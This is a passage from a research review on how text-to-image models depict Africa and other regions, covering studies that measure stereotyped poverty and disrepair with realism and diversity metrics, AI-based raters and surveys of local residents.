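When the prompt named only an object, precision and coverage were similar for every region, so the default pictures matched photographs from Africa about as well as photographs from Europe. This is surprising because, for malls and kitchens, the default was far from the models' African pictures and close to their American or German ones. If both results hold, that distance comes more from how the models depict Africa when prompted than from real differences between African objects and the default. However, the two studies used different objects and software, and objects such as toothbrushes look much the same everywhere.

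Adding a region to the prompt widened the gaps between regions. Measured against GeoDE photographs, pictures for Africa, West Asia and East Asia had lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Cars in Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like surroundings, which were rare in the photographs. One model showed West Asian stoves as round basins of burning coal, and another placed them outdoors. European pictures also had clichés that were uncommon in GeoDE, with cobblestones behind the bags and lit fires in the stoves.

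When Dollar Street was the reference set, adding the region to the prompt improved the scores for Africa instead of worsening them, though the other patterns mostly held. Hall and colleagues suggest that Dollar Street has more in common with the stereotyped pictures because it contains more low-income settings and, with no minimum size for the object, shows more background. The same generated pictures can therefore score as less realistic than the default against one set of photographs and more realistic against another. Neither set is a random sample of African homes, so the scores cannot establish how far the models exaggerate.

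Newer models did not do better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally beat both editions of 2.1. The researchers suggest this may be because further training on attractive pictures made the later version's images less like ordinary places. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to SDXL and a faster version, SDXL-Turbo. Africa and West Asia still had the worst combinations of realism and diversity, and version 1.5 was still the strongest model overall. SDXL brought Africa closer to Europe in diversity and consistency, but SDXL-Turbo lost most of that gain.

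Astolfi and colleagues also varied a setting called the guidance scale, $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt, $g(p)$, and another without it, $g(\varnothing)$, and the program combines them:

$$g(\varnothing) + \lambda\,\bigl(g(p) - g(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, the program exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. Hall and colleagues used a value of 7. Higher guidance usually made pictures more realistic and truer to the prompt but less varied, and the gaps between regions grew as realism increased. Astolfi and colleagues concluded that pushing for realism might worsen stereotypes. If "in Africa" moves a picture towards a dirt road, stronger guidance would presumably move it further.

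### The car and the road behind it

A low score for "car in Africa" could come from the car or from the background. Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*. They used software to outline the object in each picture, then calculated precision and coverage separately for the object and the background. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GeoDE, and dropped three kinds of object that the software could not outline reliably. The remaining 24 included cars, front doors and storefronts, but no houses.

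The backgrounds were less realistic than the objects, with an average precision of 0.48 against 0.62. They also differed more by region. Africa had the lowest background coverage, 0.28, about half that of Southeast Asia. For objects, the best region scored only 1.2 times as high as the worst. The missing backgrounds were mostly unremarkable. The model rarely showed objects in Africa against paved streets, plain buildings, grey concrete or neutral indoor scenes, although GeoDE contains many such photographs.

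Africa's background precision, however, was fairly high. Sureddy and colleagues think a few photographs were responsible. Most generated backgrounds were sandy and plain, and the few real African photographs with similar backgrounds each matched many of them, in some cases more than 50. Unusual photographs can match more images because their neighbours are distant, which gives them large spheres. A model can therefore score well for realism by repeating a real but uncommon scene, so precision is best read alongside coverage.

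The most direct evidence of disrepair comes from Sureddy and colleagues, who inspected all the generated cars for Africa and found that more than 90% were dirty and rusty. None was a red sedan, though GeoDE has photographs of red sedans in Africa. They give no matching figure for cars in Europe, and separate counts of dirt and rust would have been more useful, because dirt is easier to remove. Still, the finding provides a rate, which the early examples of broken cars lacked. The automatic scores measure upkeep poorly. Africa's scores for objects were not far below those of other regions despite the condition of the cars, partly because cars are only one of 24 kinds of object and partly because the scores do not single out rust.

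### Continents, countries and cities

Naming a country instead of a continent in the prompt usually widened the range of pictures. Hall and colleagues found that coverage rose in most regions for every model except GLIDE, an early OpenAI model, whose coverage still rose for Africa. Precision generally fell little, if at all. Pictures of cars in African countries included sedans as well as SUVs, and the settings, though still mostly rural, had more roads and buildings.

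Part of this gain may come from the study's design. The pictures for Africa now came from prompts for three countries, and combining three narrow sets gives a more varied one even if no single country's pictures became more varied. The three countries were also the main sources of GeoDE's African photographs, so the new prompts matched the reference photographs more closely. Comparing generated pictures of Nigeria only with photographs from Nigeria would avoid both problems.

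Translating the prompt did not have the same benefit. In a small trial with Arabic, Hausa and Zulu, Hall and colleagues found that the pictures were still stereotyped and matched the prompt less often.

The form of the place name also mattered. When Sureddy and colleagues replaced prompts such as "bag in Europe" with "European bag" for the same objects, average background coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.46, and the worst region's score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The backgrounds became plainer and more varied, but their average precision fell by 3%. A likely reason is that "in Africa" sets the location of the whole scene, while "African" does not.

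This seems to conflict with the experience of Naik and Nushi, who avoided adjectives because they produced flags. The difference may be that their adjectives referred to countries, and most continents have no familiar flag. Nouns can produce flags too, as Hall and colleagues saw in some of the least consistent pictures of bags from prompts that named a country.

The same narrowing occurs with a rich country. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) asked two newer models, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for street-view photographs of "USA", each of the 50 states and each state capital. They generated 150 pictures per place and compared places with the Fréchet distance,

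$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding for a place and $\Sigma$ describes how its pictures vary around that average. Two places with the same average can therefore still be far apart if one has more varied streets, which a comparison of averages alone would miss.

Both models produced distinct landscapes for many states, including deserts and mountains, but mostly dense city streets for "USA". In FLUX.1-schnell, New Jersey was closest to "USA", at a distance of 332, and Hawaii was furthest, at 2,595. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, distances ranged from 414 for Illinois to 3,353 for Arizona. Even a perfectly balanced set of American streets would differ from Hawaii's, so the lean towards cities is clearer from which places came closest than from the size of the distances.

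Both broad names narrow the range of scenes, but in opposite directions. Images prompted with "USA" leave out deserts and small towns, while those prompted with "Africa" leave out paved streets and plain buildings.

A more exact name helps only if the model knows the place. FLUX.1-schnell gave three small US state capitals, Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre, European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, buildings like those of ancient Greece. Models could make similar mistakes with an African town that has few captioned photographs online, and a prompt for Alexandria might produce a street in Virginia instead of Egypt. Beneduce and colleagues tested no African places, but they warn that such failures may be worse for countries that are less visible in web data. They compared the generated pictures only with one another, so a city that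 looks distinctive and consistent in their results may still look nothing like the real one.

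## Scoring wealth and upkeep directly

Embedding distances and realism scores don't single out disrepair, so measuring it requires asking about it directly. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, make this practical for very large sets of pictures. In *GeoDiv* (February 2026), Abhipsa Basu, Mohana Singh and colleagues used such a model to rate 160,000 generated pictures separately for wealth and upkeep.

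The pictures came from four models that anyone can download (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev), so the scores don't cover DALL-E or other closed products. The prompts had the form "a photo of a house in Nigeria" and combined 16 countries with houses, backyards, shopfronts, cars, stoves, cooking pots, chairs, bags, dogs and plates of food. Each model generated 250 pictures per combination. This is a paired test with 16 versions instead of two, so the results for India or Colombia can show whether a low score for Nigeria is unusual. Nigeria and Egypt are the only African countries included. Every prompt names a country, so there are no pictures from prompts without one for comparison.

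### What the two scales measure

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence and maintenance. Affluence is how rich the whole picture looks, from impoverished to luxurious. Maintenance is the physical condition of the main object, from severely damaged to pristine. A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, presumably because the setting looked poor but the pot was sound. An Egyptian sports car scored 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance because its bonnet was dusty. Across all the pictures, the two scores correlate at 0.5, so objects in richer-looking scenes tend to be in better condition, with many exceptions.

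The sports car also shows that a low maintenance score doesn't always mean dilapidation. Both dirt and damage lower the score, and even a new car soon gets dusty in a dry place. In the version of the affluence scale that human raters saw, the description of the lowest level starts with "severe visible decay", and some of the higher levels mention upkeep too. The affluence scale therefore partly measures disrepair, so some of its correlation with the maintenance scale comes from how the scales are defined.

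Maintenance scores also exclude the surroundings. If a prompt is for a car and the image shows a collapsing wall behind it, only the affluence score should fall. The maintenance scores for houses and shopfronts reflect the condition of buildings.

### Nigeria, India and Colombia

India, Nigeria and Colombia had the lowest scores, with a combined average of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom had the highest, at 3.53 and 4.30. The gap is wider for affluence than for maintenance. A maintenance score of 3 means something is intact and working but scuffed or faded, so on average the models depicted the first three countries more as poor than as falling apart.

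These averages cover very different things, though. Dogs and plates of food averaged 4.66 for maintenance across all countries, and neither can really be dilapidated. Stoves and cooking pots averaged 3.20. The paper's appendix has separate scores for Nigerian houses, which are closer to the question of run-down surroundings:

| Pictures | Model | Affluence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses in Nigeria | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
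| Houses in Nigeria | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| Houses in Nigeria | FLUX.1 | 4.15 | 4.99 |
| Cars in Indonesia | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Everything, all 16 countries | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Everything, all 16 countries | FLUX.1 | 3.82 | 4.73 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1's Nigerian houses averaged 2.02 for maintenance, which corresponds to noticeable wear, dirt and small missing parts. This score supports what Bianchi and colleagues had seen by eye in version 1.4. In Stable Diffusion 3, the maintenance score was 1.8 points higher, but affluence was only 0.4 points higher. That model drew well-kept houses on bare earth, so most of the disrepair had gone but the look of poverty remained. A researcher checking pictures for "stereotypes of poverty" in general could easily miss this change.

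The Indonesian cars scored about as low as the Nigerian houses, and Basu and colleagues had already noticed old, dilapidated cars in pictures of India. The cause of the low scores therefore isn't specific to Africa.

The rating model also answered fixed questions about visible details, and its answers help explain the low affluence scores. They are also the source of the contrast between unpaved Nigerian roads and paved American ones. Stable Diffusion 3 surrounded houses in Nigeria, India and Egypt with dirt or gravel, never paving. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew only single-burner stoves for the same three countries and only stoves with several burners for the United States and the United Kingdom. Nigerian backyards had no patio or deck in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3. These details suggest low incomes, or in some cases a different climate or way of building, but none of them is a sign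 of disrepair.

Where a model places an object can also affect the score. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew 99% of cooking pots and 84% of stoves outdoors, while more than 90% of GeoDE's real photographs of these objects show them indoors. Because the affluence score covers the whole picture, a stove in good condition may score low if it stands in a bare yard. These figures combine all the countries, so they can't explain why Nigeria scores lower than Japan, but they may explain part of the difference between models, since FLUX.1 drew 88% of its stoves indoors.

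### How much the pictures vary

An average of 3 could mean that every house is middling or that half are ruins and half are mansions. *GeoDiv* therefore also measures how evenly the pictures spread over the five levels. If $p_i$ is the share of pictures at level $i$ and $K$ is the number of levels, the diversity score is

$$D = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right) - 1}{K-1}.$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the ratings. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of levels in use. If all the pictures are rated at one level, the entropy is 0, its exponential is 1, and the diversity score is 0. If they split evenly between two of the five levels, the entropy is $\ln 2$, its exponential is 2, and the score is $(2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$. An even spread over all five levels scores 1.

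The score doesn't depend on which levels the pictures fall into. An even split between ruined and pristine houses scores 0.25, and so does an even split between levels 3 and 4. A high score therefore doesn't mean the pictures are flattering or accurate.

The researchers applied the same formula to visible features such as the shape of the roof and the type of road. They averaged the results for affluence, maintenance, object and background into one diversity score per country. Egypt had the highest score, 0.41, and India the lowest, 0.34. Nigeria, at 0.39, scored higher than the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, so the models' pictures of those rich countries were at least as repetitive as their pictures of Nigeria. Across the 16 countries, diversity was slightly lower where GDP per person was higher, but with so few countries, the correlation of −0.28 could easily be due to chance.

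Egypt ranks first overall, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 99% of Egyptian houses stone walls. A country can rank high because its bags or backgrounds vary, even if its houses all look the same, so Egypt's rank doesn't mean that the models drew it well. The difference between first and last place is also small.

### The polished pictures of FLUX.1

FLUX.1 is the exception to the pattern of poor and worn pictures. Its houses scored above 4 for affluence and close to 5 for maintenance in Nigeria and India, as they did in the United States and the United Kingdom. The average maintenance score for Nigeria was 4.99, so at most a few of the 250 houses scored below 5. The houses had several storeys, a porch and a chimney, though chimneys are of little use in most of Nigeria. Many resembled homes in a wealthy Western suburb.

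However, FLUX.1's pictures varied less than average in maintenance. Its diversity score was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.34 across the four models. A set would score about 0.15 if four in five pictures had the same rating and the rest shared another. For affluence, all four models had diversity scores of about 0.35, so FLUX.1's pictures, though wealthier, were no more varied in wealth than the others'.

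Some associations with Africa remained. FLUX.1 usually put cars on paved surfaces but tended to put them on unpaved ones for Nigeria and Egypt. It also showed lit shopfronts everywhere except in Nigeria. A test that checked only for broken walls would pass these pictures, even though they poorly represent Nigerian streets.

Results for FLUX.1 also depend more on the wording of the prompt than those for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers compared diversity rankings for the United States, Colombia, India and Egypt after changing "a photo of a house in" to "a house located in", with similar changes for chairs and stoves. The new rankings correlated with the old at 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 0.45 for FLUX.1. The researchers suggest that "located" encourages more built-up settings.

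### Comparison with real photographs

Gemini also rated photographs from GeoDE. Their diversity score for maintenance was 0.61, or about 3.4 effective levels, compared with 2.4 for the generated pictures. For affluence, the photographs were only slightly more varied than the generated pictures. The models therefore seem worse at showing the ordinary mix of worn and new things than the mix of rich and poor. But GeoDE's contributors needed smartphones, so the photographs probably understate the range of wealth.

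The comparison is more reliable for Nigeria than for most countries because Nigeria supplied 2,018 of the photographs, more than any other country, including 307 of houses. The examples in the paper show rural, suburban and urban homes in varied condition, unlike the rural scenes from Stable Diffusion and the suburban ones from FLUX.1. Egypt supplied only 20 photographs of houses. In the researchers' tests, diversity scores fluctuated with fewer than 50 pictures and settled at about 100 to 150, so a score for Egyptian houses would be unreliable. The comparison included no photographs from India, one of the three lowest-scoring countries, or from the United States.

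Knowing how much real houses vary is also different from knowing how many are run-down. A direct measure of exaggeration would subtract the real rate from the rate in the pictures. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, did this for people's appearance. If a trait appears in a share $P$ of the pictures and a share $P^*$ of the real population, its stereotype score is

$$\max(0,\; P - P^*).$$

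They estimated that 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, but Stable Diffusion 3 put one on 69% of the Iranians it drew, which gives a score of 68.8 percentage points. The scores cover Iranians, Indians and Mexicans but no African nationality, and none of them concerns poverty or buildings.

For houses, the same method would need an agreed standard for disrepair and an estimate of how many Nigerian homes are in disrepair. Dehdashtian and colleagues had no good statistics on traditional clothing either, so they assumed a real rate of 50%. A score calculated this way depends heavily on the assumed rate. The formula also counts only excess over the real rate, so FLUX.1's spotless Nigerian houses would get a perfect score of 0 for disrepair. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore also measured variety, and found that Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes reduced a stereotype while varying the trait less.

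No other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored the disrepair of generated scenes by country, so the figures above depend heavily on how well Gemini judges images.

### Whether the automatic rater is fair

To check Gemini's ratings, the researchers recruited three people in each of 14 countries. Each person rated 40 pictures of their own country on the same two scales. Gemini's scores had an average rank correlation with theirs of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.61 on both scales, so Gemini did about as well as could be expected. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched people better on maintenance, at 0.76, but the researchers preferred Gemini because it was better at the questions about visible details.

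The researchers could not find raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so Egypt was the only African country in the check. Gemini did worse there than average, scoring 0.62 for affluence and 0.58 for maintenance, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for India. The Egyptian pictures don't seem to have been unusually hard to judge, since Qwen2.5-VL, which anyone can download, reached 0.86 for maintenance on them. With 40 pictures, some of that difference may be due to chance.

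A larger problem is that the 0.76 and 0.69 are averages of correlations within each country. A rank correlation measures whether two raters put pictures in the same order, not whether they give the same marks. If Gemini marked every Nigerian picture one point too low, the order and the correlation would not change, but Nigeria would look a point poorer than it should. The check therefore cannot rule out the bias that matters most for comparing countries. Comparing each country's average human score with Gemini's would partly address this, although people in different countries may also mean different things by "moderate affluence". Having the same people rate pictures from several countries would avoid this problem.

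Repeating the whole process on the same pictures of Indian houses changed the diversity scores by only about 0.01. This shows that Gemini's ratings are consistent, but they could still be biased.

Place names can influence such models. In *UrbanFeel*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed several vision-language models 100 street photographs and told them that the scene was in Cape Town, Paris or one of four other cities. This reverses the paired test by keeping the picture fixed and changing the place name. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL generally judged the streets less favourably when given a city name, two other models judged them more favourably, and one hardly changed. Northern city names led to slightly better judgments on average. But GPT-4o became much less likely to call a street wealthy when told it was in Paris or Milan, and sometimes rated those cities below Cape Town.

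He and colleagues suggest that an ordinary street falls short of what a model associates with Paris. If Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they did not test, behaves similarly, it might rate a shabby house more harshly on a London street than on one in Lagos. *GeoDiv* would then understate the gap between rich and poor countries. The opposite bias is equally possible.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) also found errors that narrow the differences between places. Four models judged whether street photographs from 56 cities looked safe. Their city rankings roughly matched those from the reference labels, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, but they called too few scenes unsafe and were too lenient in the least safe cities, many of them in the Global South. A rater that avoids harsh marks could also give a ruined house a 2 instead of a 1, although looking safe is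 not the same as being in good repair.

Any bias Gemini has against a country matters less when comparing image models. If Gemini marks all Nigerian houses down, it should do so for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, so the rise in the maintenance score from 2.02 to 3.81 is probably real. The comparison with FLUX.1 is a little less secure, since Gemini may not recognise a suburban villa with a chimney as Nigerian and so may not mark it down.

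Automatic raters seem to do worst where a judgment depends on local knowledge. *GeoDiv* tested a third scale, for how strongly a picture reflected local culture, but Gemini's agreement with human raters on it was only 0.41, and the main index excludes it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested a remedy with two disability organisations in Kenya and one in the United States. One representative of each organisation rated whether generated pictures showed its community as it wished to be shown, and the researchers trained a separate model on each representative's ratings. These models matched the representatives' ratings significantly better than ordinary vision-language models did. The ratings did not cover disrepair, and each set came from only one person. But the models' performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, which Nigerian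 raters could supply for houses and streets in a few days.

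## What people who live in these places say about the images

*GeoDiv* used human raters mainly to check a machine. Other studies treat residents' answers as the main evidence, because people know what the houses and streets around them look like. Residents say that adding their country's name makes pictures look more like home, even though the name also tends to make African scenes look poorer and more worn.

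### Likeness ratings in 27 countries

For *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Abhipsa Basu, Venkatesh Babu and Danish Pruthi recruited 540 people in 27 countries through two websites that pay for small online tasks. Each person rated 80 pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The pictures covered ten common nouns: city, beach, house, road, park, kitchen, festival, wedding, dress and flag. For a house, people rated how well the picture reflected the houses in their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed trick questions, such as one with a picture of mangoes labelled as apples.

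Half the pictures came from default prompts, which named no country, and half from prompts that named the rater's country. The average score was 2.39 without the country name and 3.49 with it. South Africa was the only African country with enough responses to include.

| Raters in | DALL-E 2, no country | DALL-E 2, country named | Stable Diffusion, no country | Stable Diffusion, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
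| South Africa | 2.70 | 3.49 | 2.78 | 3.02 |
| United States | 3.24 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| India | 3.44 | 4.00 | 3.03 | 3.48 |
| Mexico | 2.74 | 4.18 | 2.45 | 3.49 |
| Japan | 1.97 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.13 |
| All 27 countries | 2.34 | 3.78 | 2.44 | 3.19 |

Across both models, South Africans gave the default pictures 2.74 on average, the fourth-highest score of any country, and the pictures with their country's name 3.25, the fourth-lowest. Adding the name raised the score by only 0.51 points, less than half the average gain. For Stable Diffusion the gain was 0.24, which may be due to chance, since each of the two scores has a margin of error of more than half a point. The default parks and kitchens may already have resembled what many of these South Africans see every day, or the pictures of "South Africa" may have been inaccurate, but the averages don't show which.

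The paper gives a separate score for only one of the ten nouns, "house". DALL-E 2's default houses got 3.95 from people in the United States and Canada and 2.09 from everyone else, as one would expect from a Western default. The paper gives no separate scores for roads, cities, beaches or parks, or for South African houses, so the survey doesn't show how South Africans judged the outdoor scenes.

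Some of the gain may have little to do with surroundings. A flag is either right or wrong, and raters agreed more about flags than about any other noun. If naming the country turned a foreign flag (a score of 1) into the correct one (a score of 5), that alone would add 0.4 points to an average over ten nouns, which is most of South Africa's 0.51. Basu, Babu and Pruthi also asked for a "typical" house only when they named a country. They wanted the most common kind of house, but the word may also push a model towards clichés.

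Image quality also complicates the likeness ratings, because participants said that realism had influenced them to a moderate extent. On average, participants rated images as more realistic when the prompt named a country. In South Africa, however, Stable Diffusion's realism ratings fell from 3.44 to 3.06 when the prompt named the country, which may have held the likeness score down.

### How a poorer picture can get a better score

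Residents judged one picture at a time in the survey. Someone who sees a small house with a rusted roof can truthfully answer that there are houses like it nearby, and will probably rate it higher than an American villa. The next few pictures may also show rusted roofs, but the survey had no question about whether the pictures as a group leave out houses in good repair.

An invented town shows how much this matters. Suppose that 60% of the residents live among worn houses and 40% among well-kept ones. Everyone gives 4 to a picture of their own kind of house, 2 to the other local kind and 1 to an American villa. If a share $p_k$ of the pictures shows houses of kind $k$, and residents give that kind an average mark of $r_k$, the model's score is

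$$\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k.$$

The default pictures all show American villas and score 1. Pictures of worn local houses average $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.2$, and pictures of well-kept ones average 2.8. A model that draws only worn houses therefore scores higher (3.2) than one that reproduces the town's real mix (3.04). A model always gets the highest score by drawing only the best-rated kind of house.

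So the likeness ratings do not really conflict with the evidence of stereotyping. Adding the country's name to the prompt replaces a foreign scene with a local one, which raises the score. If the model shows only the poorer local scenes, the score hardly changes or even improves. The pictures of African men with their houses and cars in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, all of which showed signs of poverty, might well have scored higher than pictures of American villas in a survey of this kind.

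Detecting a skew requires a different comparison. Jha and colleagues compared pictures from prompts that gave only a nationality with pictures from prompts that added either a stereotyped or a non-stereotyped attribute. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were more similar to the stereotyped set. For Ugandans, the similarity was 0.972 to the stereotyped pictures and 0.953 to the others. Gaps like this are small, and the pictures show people, not buildings, but the method does show the direction of a model's skew. A survey could do something similar by asking raters whether each house looks more worn than the houses near them, less worn, or about the same. No study seems to have done this.

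### Residents and outsiders

When residents are hard to recruit, researchers might ask people elsewhere instead. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a follow-up to *DIG In*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference this makes. They had 20 annotators in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and shopfronts. Some were photographs from GeoDE, and the rest came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the paid model in *DIG In*. For each of 6,600 pictures, one person in each region ticked all the regions that have similar objects, then did the same for the background.

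Annotators recognised their own region in real photographs more often than outsiders did. The results for generated pictures were mixed, so the researchers looked at individual disagreements. Residents often recognised their region in plain scenes, such as a car on an unremarkable street, when outsiders did not. Rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure were often accepted as African by outsiders but not by annotators in Africa. The groups also disagreed about what some pictures showed, with outsiders seeing a cooking pot in certain pictures generated for Africa where annotators in Africa said there was none.

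Comments from 23 of the annotators help explain the pattern. One person in Europe identified African scenes by houses that "were not developed" and by simple tools. Others searched Google for pictures to compare, which may bring web stereotypes into the ratings. But annotators in every region mentioned stereotypes, and only five of the comments came from Africa, so the comments are weak evidence about how African raters think.

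Hall and colleagues also observed that the generated backgrounds for Africa were often rural, while GeoDE rarely shows such scenes. They give no count, but the observation agrees with Sureddy and colleagues' measurements of backgrounds.

CLIP scores seem to favor the same pictures that outsiders prefer. When Hall and colleagues used CLIP to score how well pictures fit the name of a region, generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia could score 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs. In the 27-country survey, CLIP scores matched residents' choice of which of two pictures looked more like home in only 52.4% of cases, barely better than chance. Neither distant raters nor CLIP can replace residents' judgments, and both may favor pictures that residents reject.

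The question Hall and colleagues asked was imprecise, since ticking "Africa" meant only that such a background exists somewhere on the continent, not that it is common. An annotator in Lagos may also know little about villages in Mali. Only one person per region saw each picture, so a disagreement between the African and European annotators may reflect individual rather than regional differences.

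### The same complaint in South Asia

Ratings show how much people object to a picture but not why. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held group discussions with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested things to draw, and the researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts for four models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Each participant then reviewed the pictures from four or five prompts.

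A participant from Bangladesh described "shabby and old households". One from India complained that the media reduce the region to "one economic strata", and others saw the same pattern in the generated pictures. A Pakistani participant got a dusty street with a few rickshaws for a prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar, and said the image lacked the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Another noticed that pictures of Pakistani marketplaces showed only old-fashioned open markets, not upscale modern ones.

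An Indian participant said that the pictures made indigenous villages look dirty, although the real ones are clean and beautiful even where people are poor. This comment separates poverty from disrepair more clearly than most of the ratings do, because the participant objected to how dirty the villages looked and not to how poor they looked.

Like the Iraqi and Indonesian cars, these discussions suggest that the association with disrepair extends well beyond Africa, but they do not show how common it is. The researchers chose the pictures, and the first session, about good and bad portrayals in the media, may have primed people to look for faults. Of the 36 participants, 26 were academics or worked in museums, the arts and similar fields. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the group may have been largely urban and upper-class.

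Despite the Indian complaints, people in India who took the survey rated the pictures prompted with their country's name 3.74, above the average for all countries. We would expect both results if the pictures look Indian but show too little of India. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different people and different prompts.

### African reviewers since 2024

Few comparable studies have African participants, and none of those focuses on houses or streets. *CulturalFrames* (2025) had 83 raters in South Africa, more than in any of its nine other countries, but none elsewhere in Africa.

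*The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024), a study of food images, has the widest coverage. Reviewers from Algeria, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa judged pictures of 30 dishes from their own country, generated by DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. American reviewers did the same for American dishes. DALL-E 3 drew the right food 83% of the time for the United States, but 15% for Cameroon and 54% for South Africa, the highest of the five African countries. Across the three models, Nigerian reviewers found 31.5% of the pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% for American reviewers.

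The crockery is more relevant to how surroundings are depicted. Reviewers said that African dishes often appeared in the wrong vessels, typically of rough clay, while American ones came on modern tableware. Local contributors' photographs showed a wider choice of dishes. Magomere and colleagues argue that the clay bowls present Africa as "frozen in time". A Pakistani participant in the South Asian study similarly felt that the pictures were fifty years old. Magomere and colleagues give examples of the bowls but do not count how often they appeared, and the bowls are evidence of a rustic stereotype rather than of dilapidation.

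*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing buildings. The researchers used Google's Gemini app to make 39 pictures for each of eight countries, including Uganda and Nigeria, from 13 prompts about people, food, schools, transport and celebrations. A research team member from each country and two or three other people from that country rated the pictures.

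The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning, the highest share of any country. The pictures showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected that a house doesn't have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025, and the group thought the huts did not match the rest of the scene. None of the 13 prompts asked for a house, so Gemini had added the huts as surroundings.

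The Nigerian group called only 3% of its pictures demeaning, but this is not good evidence that Gemini drew Nigeria much better, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Their average agreement was −0.06, compared with 0.28 for the Ugandans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two men in the group liked a picture of a person in Nigeria that the only woman found demeaning. She was also the only one of them who still lived there. With so few raters, replacing one could have changed the national figure considerably.

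Across the eight groups, ratings of a picture's realism and coherence had no significant link with whether people found it demeaning. Swiss evaluators saw stereotypes in all their pictures but called none of the pictures demeaning, because they matched the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. By contrast, a Ugandan evaluator feared that the pictures of Uganda would keep tourists away. A study that measured only realism or only stereotypes would miss this difference.

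People also disagree about whether a poor scene is unfair. In an earlier workshop for the same project, participants looked at a picture of African children using technology in a Congolese village. The prompt had asked for a village, so the rural setting was not an error. A South African woman thought the picture reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa, while a woman from Britain was troubled by how regimented the children looked compared with those in the picture from the default prompt.

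### Who answers, and who does not

Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to recruit people in 88 countries. They received three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria, one from Namibia and none from at least 16 other African countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania. The recruitment websites have few members in poor countries, and most of the 27 countries left in the survey are rich. The survey found no correlation between likeness scores and GDP per person, but it covered so few poor countries that this result is weak evidence about them. The researchers suspect that wider coverage might have changed the result.

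Even within a country, the people who answer are not typical. They have internet access, spare time and usually good English, and many probably live in cities. None of these studies reports ratings separately for city and countryside, although answers to a question about "your surroundings" depend on where a person lives. Someone in a Johannesburg suburb may find a default American kitchen familiar and a village street foreign, while someone in a village may feel the reverse. A mostly urban sample would therefore rate the Western default higher, and the rural pictures lower, than the country as a whole would. This could be one reason South Africans rated the default pictures so highly.

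The groups are also small. The survey averaged 20 people per country, Hall and colleagues had 20 for all of Africa, and Kiden and colleagues had three or four per country. More pictures do not help much if the same few people rate them all. The pictures in Kiden and colleagues' study may also have lacked variety, because Gemini's pictures from similar prompts were sometimes suspiciously alike. The researchers think the app may have reused parts of recent results.

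Researchers can also reach people without paid websites. To collect the dishes for their study, Magomere and colleagues built an online form that worked on slow mobile connections and asked volunteers to share it through their social networks. About 62% of contributors used a phone. Researchers could ask about the condition of nearby houses in the same way, though people tend to share a form with others much like themselves.

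## Tests of commercial image products since DALL-E 3

Google's Gemini app put thatched huts into pictures of Uganda, although none of the prompts had asked for a house. With an early version of Stable Diffusion, only the image model could have added them. In many commercial products since DALL-E 3, however, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step researchers call prompt revision. The rewritten prompt may therefore already contain a stereotyped detail.

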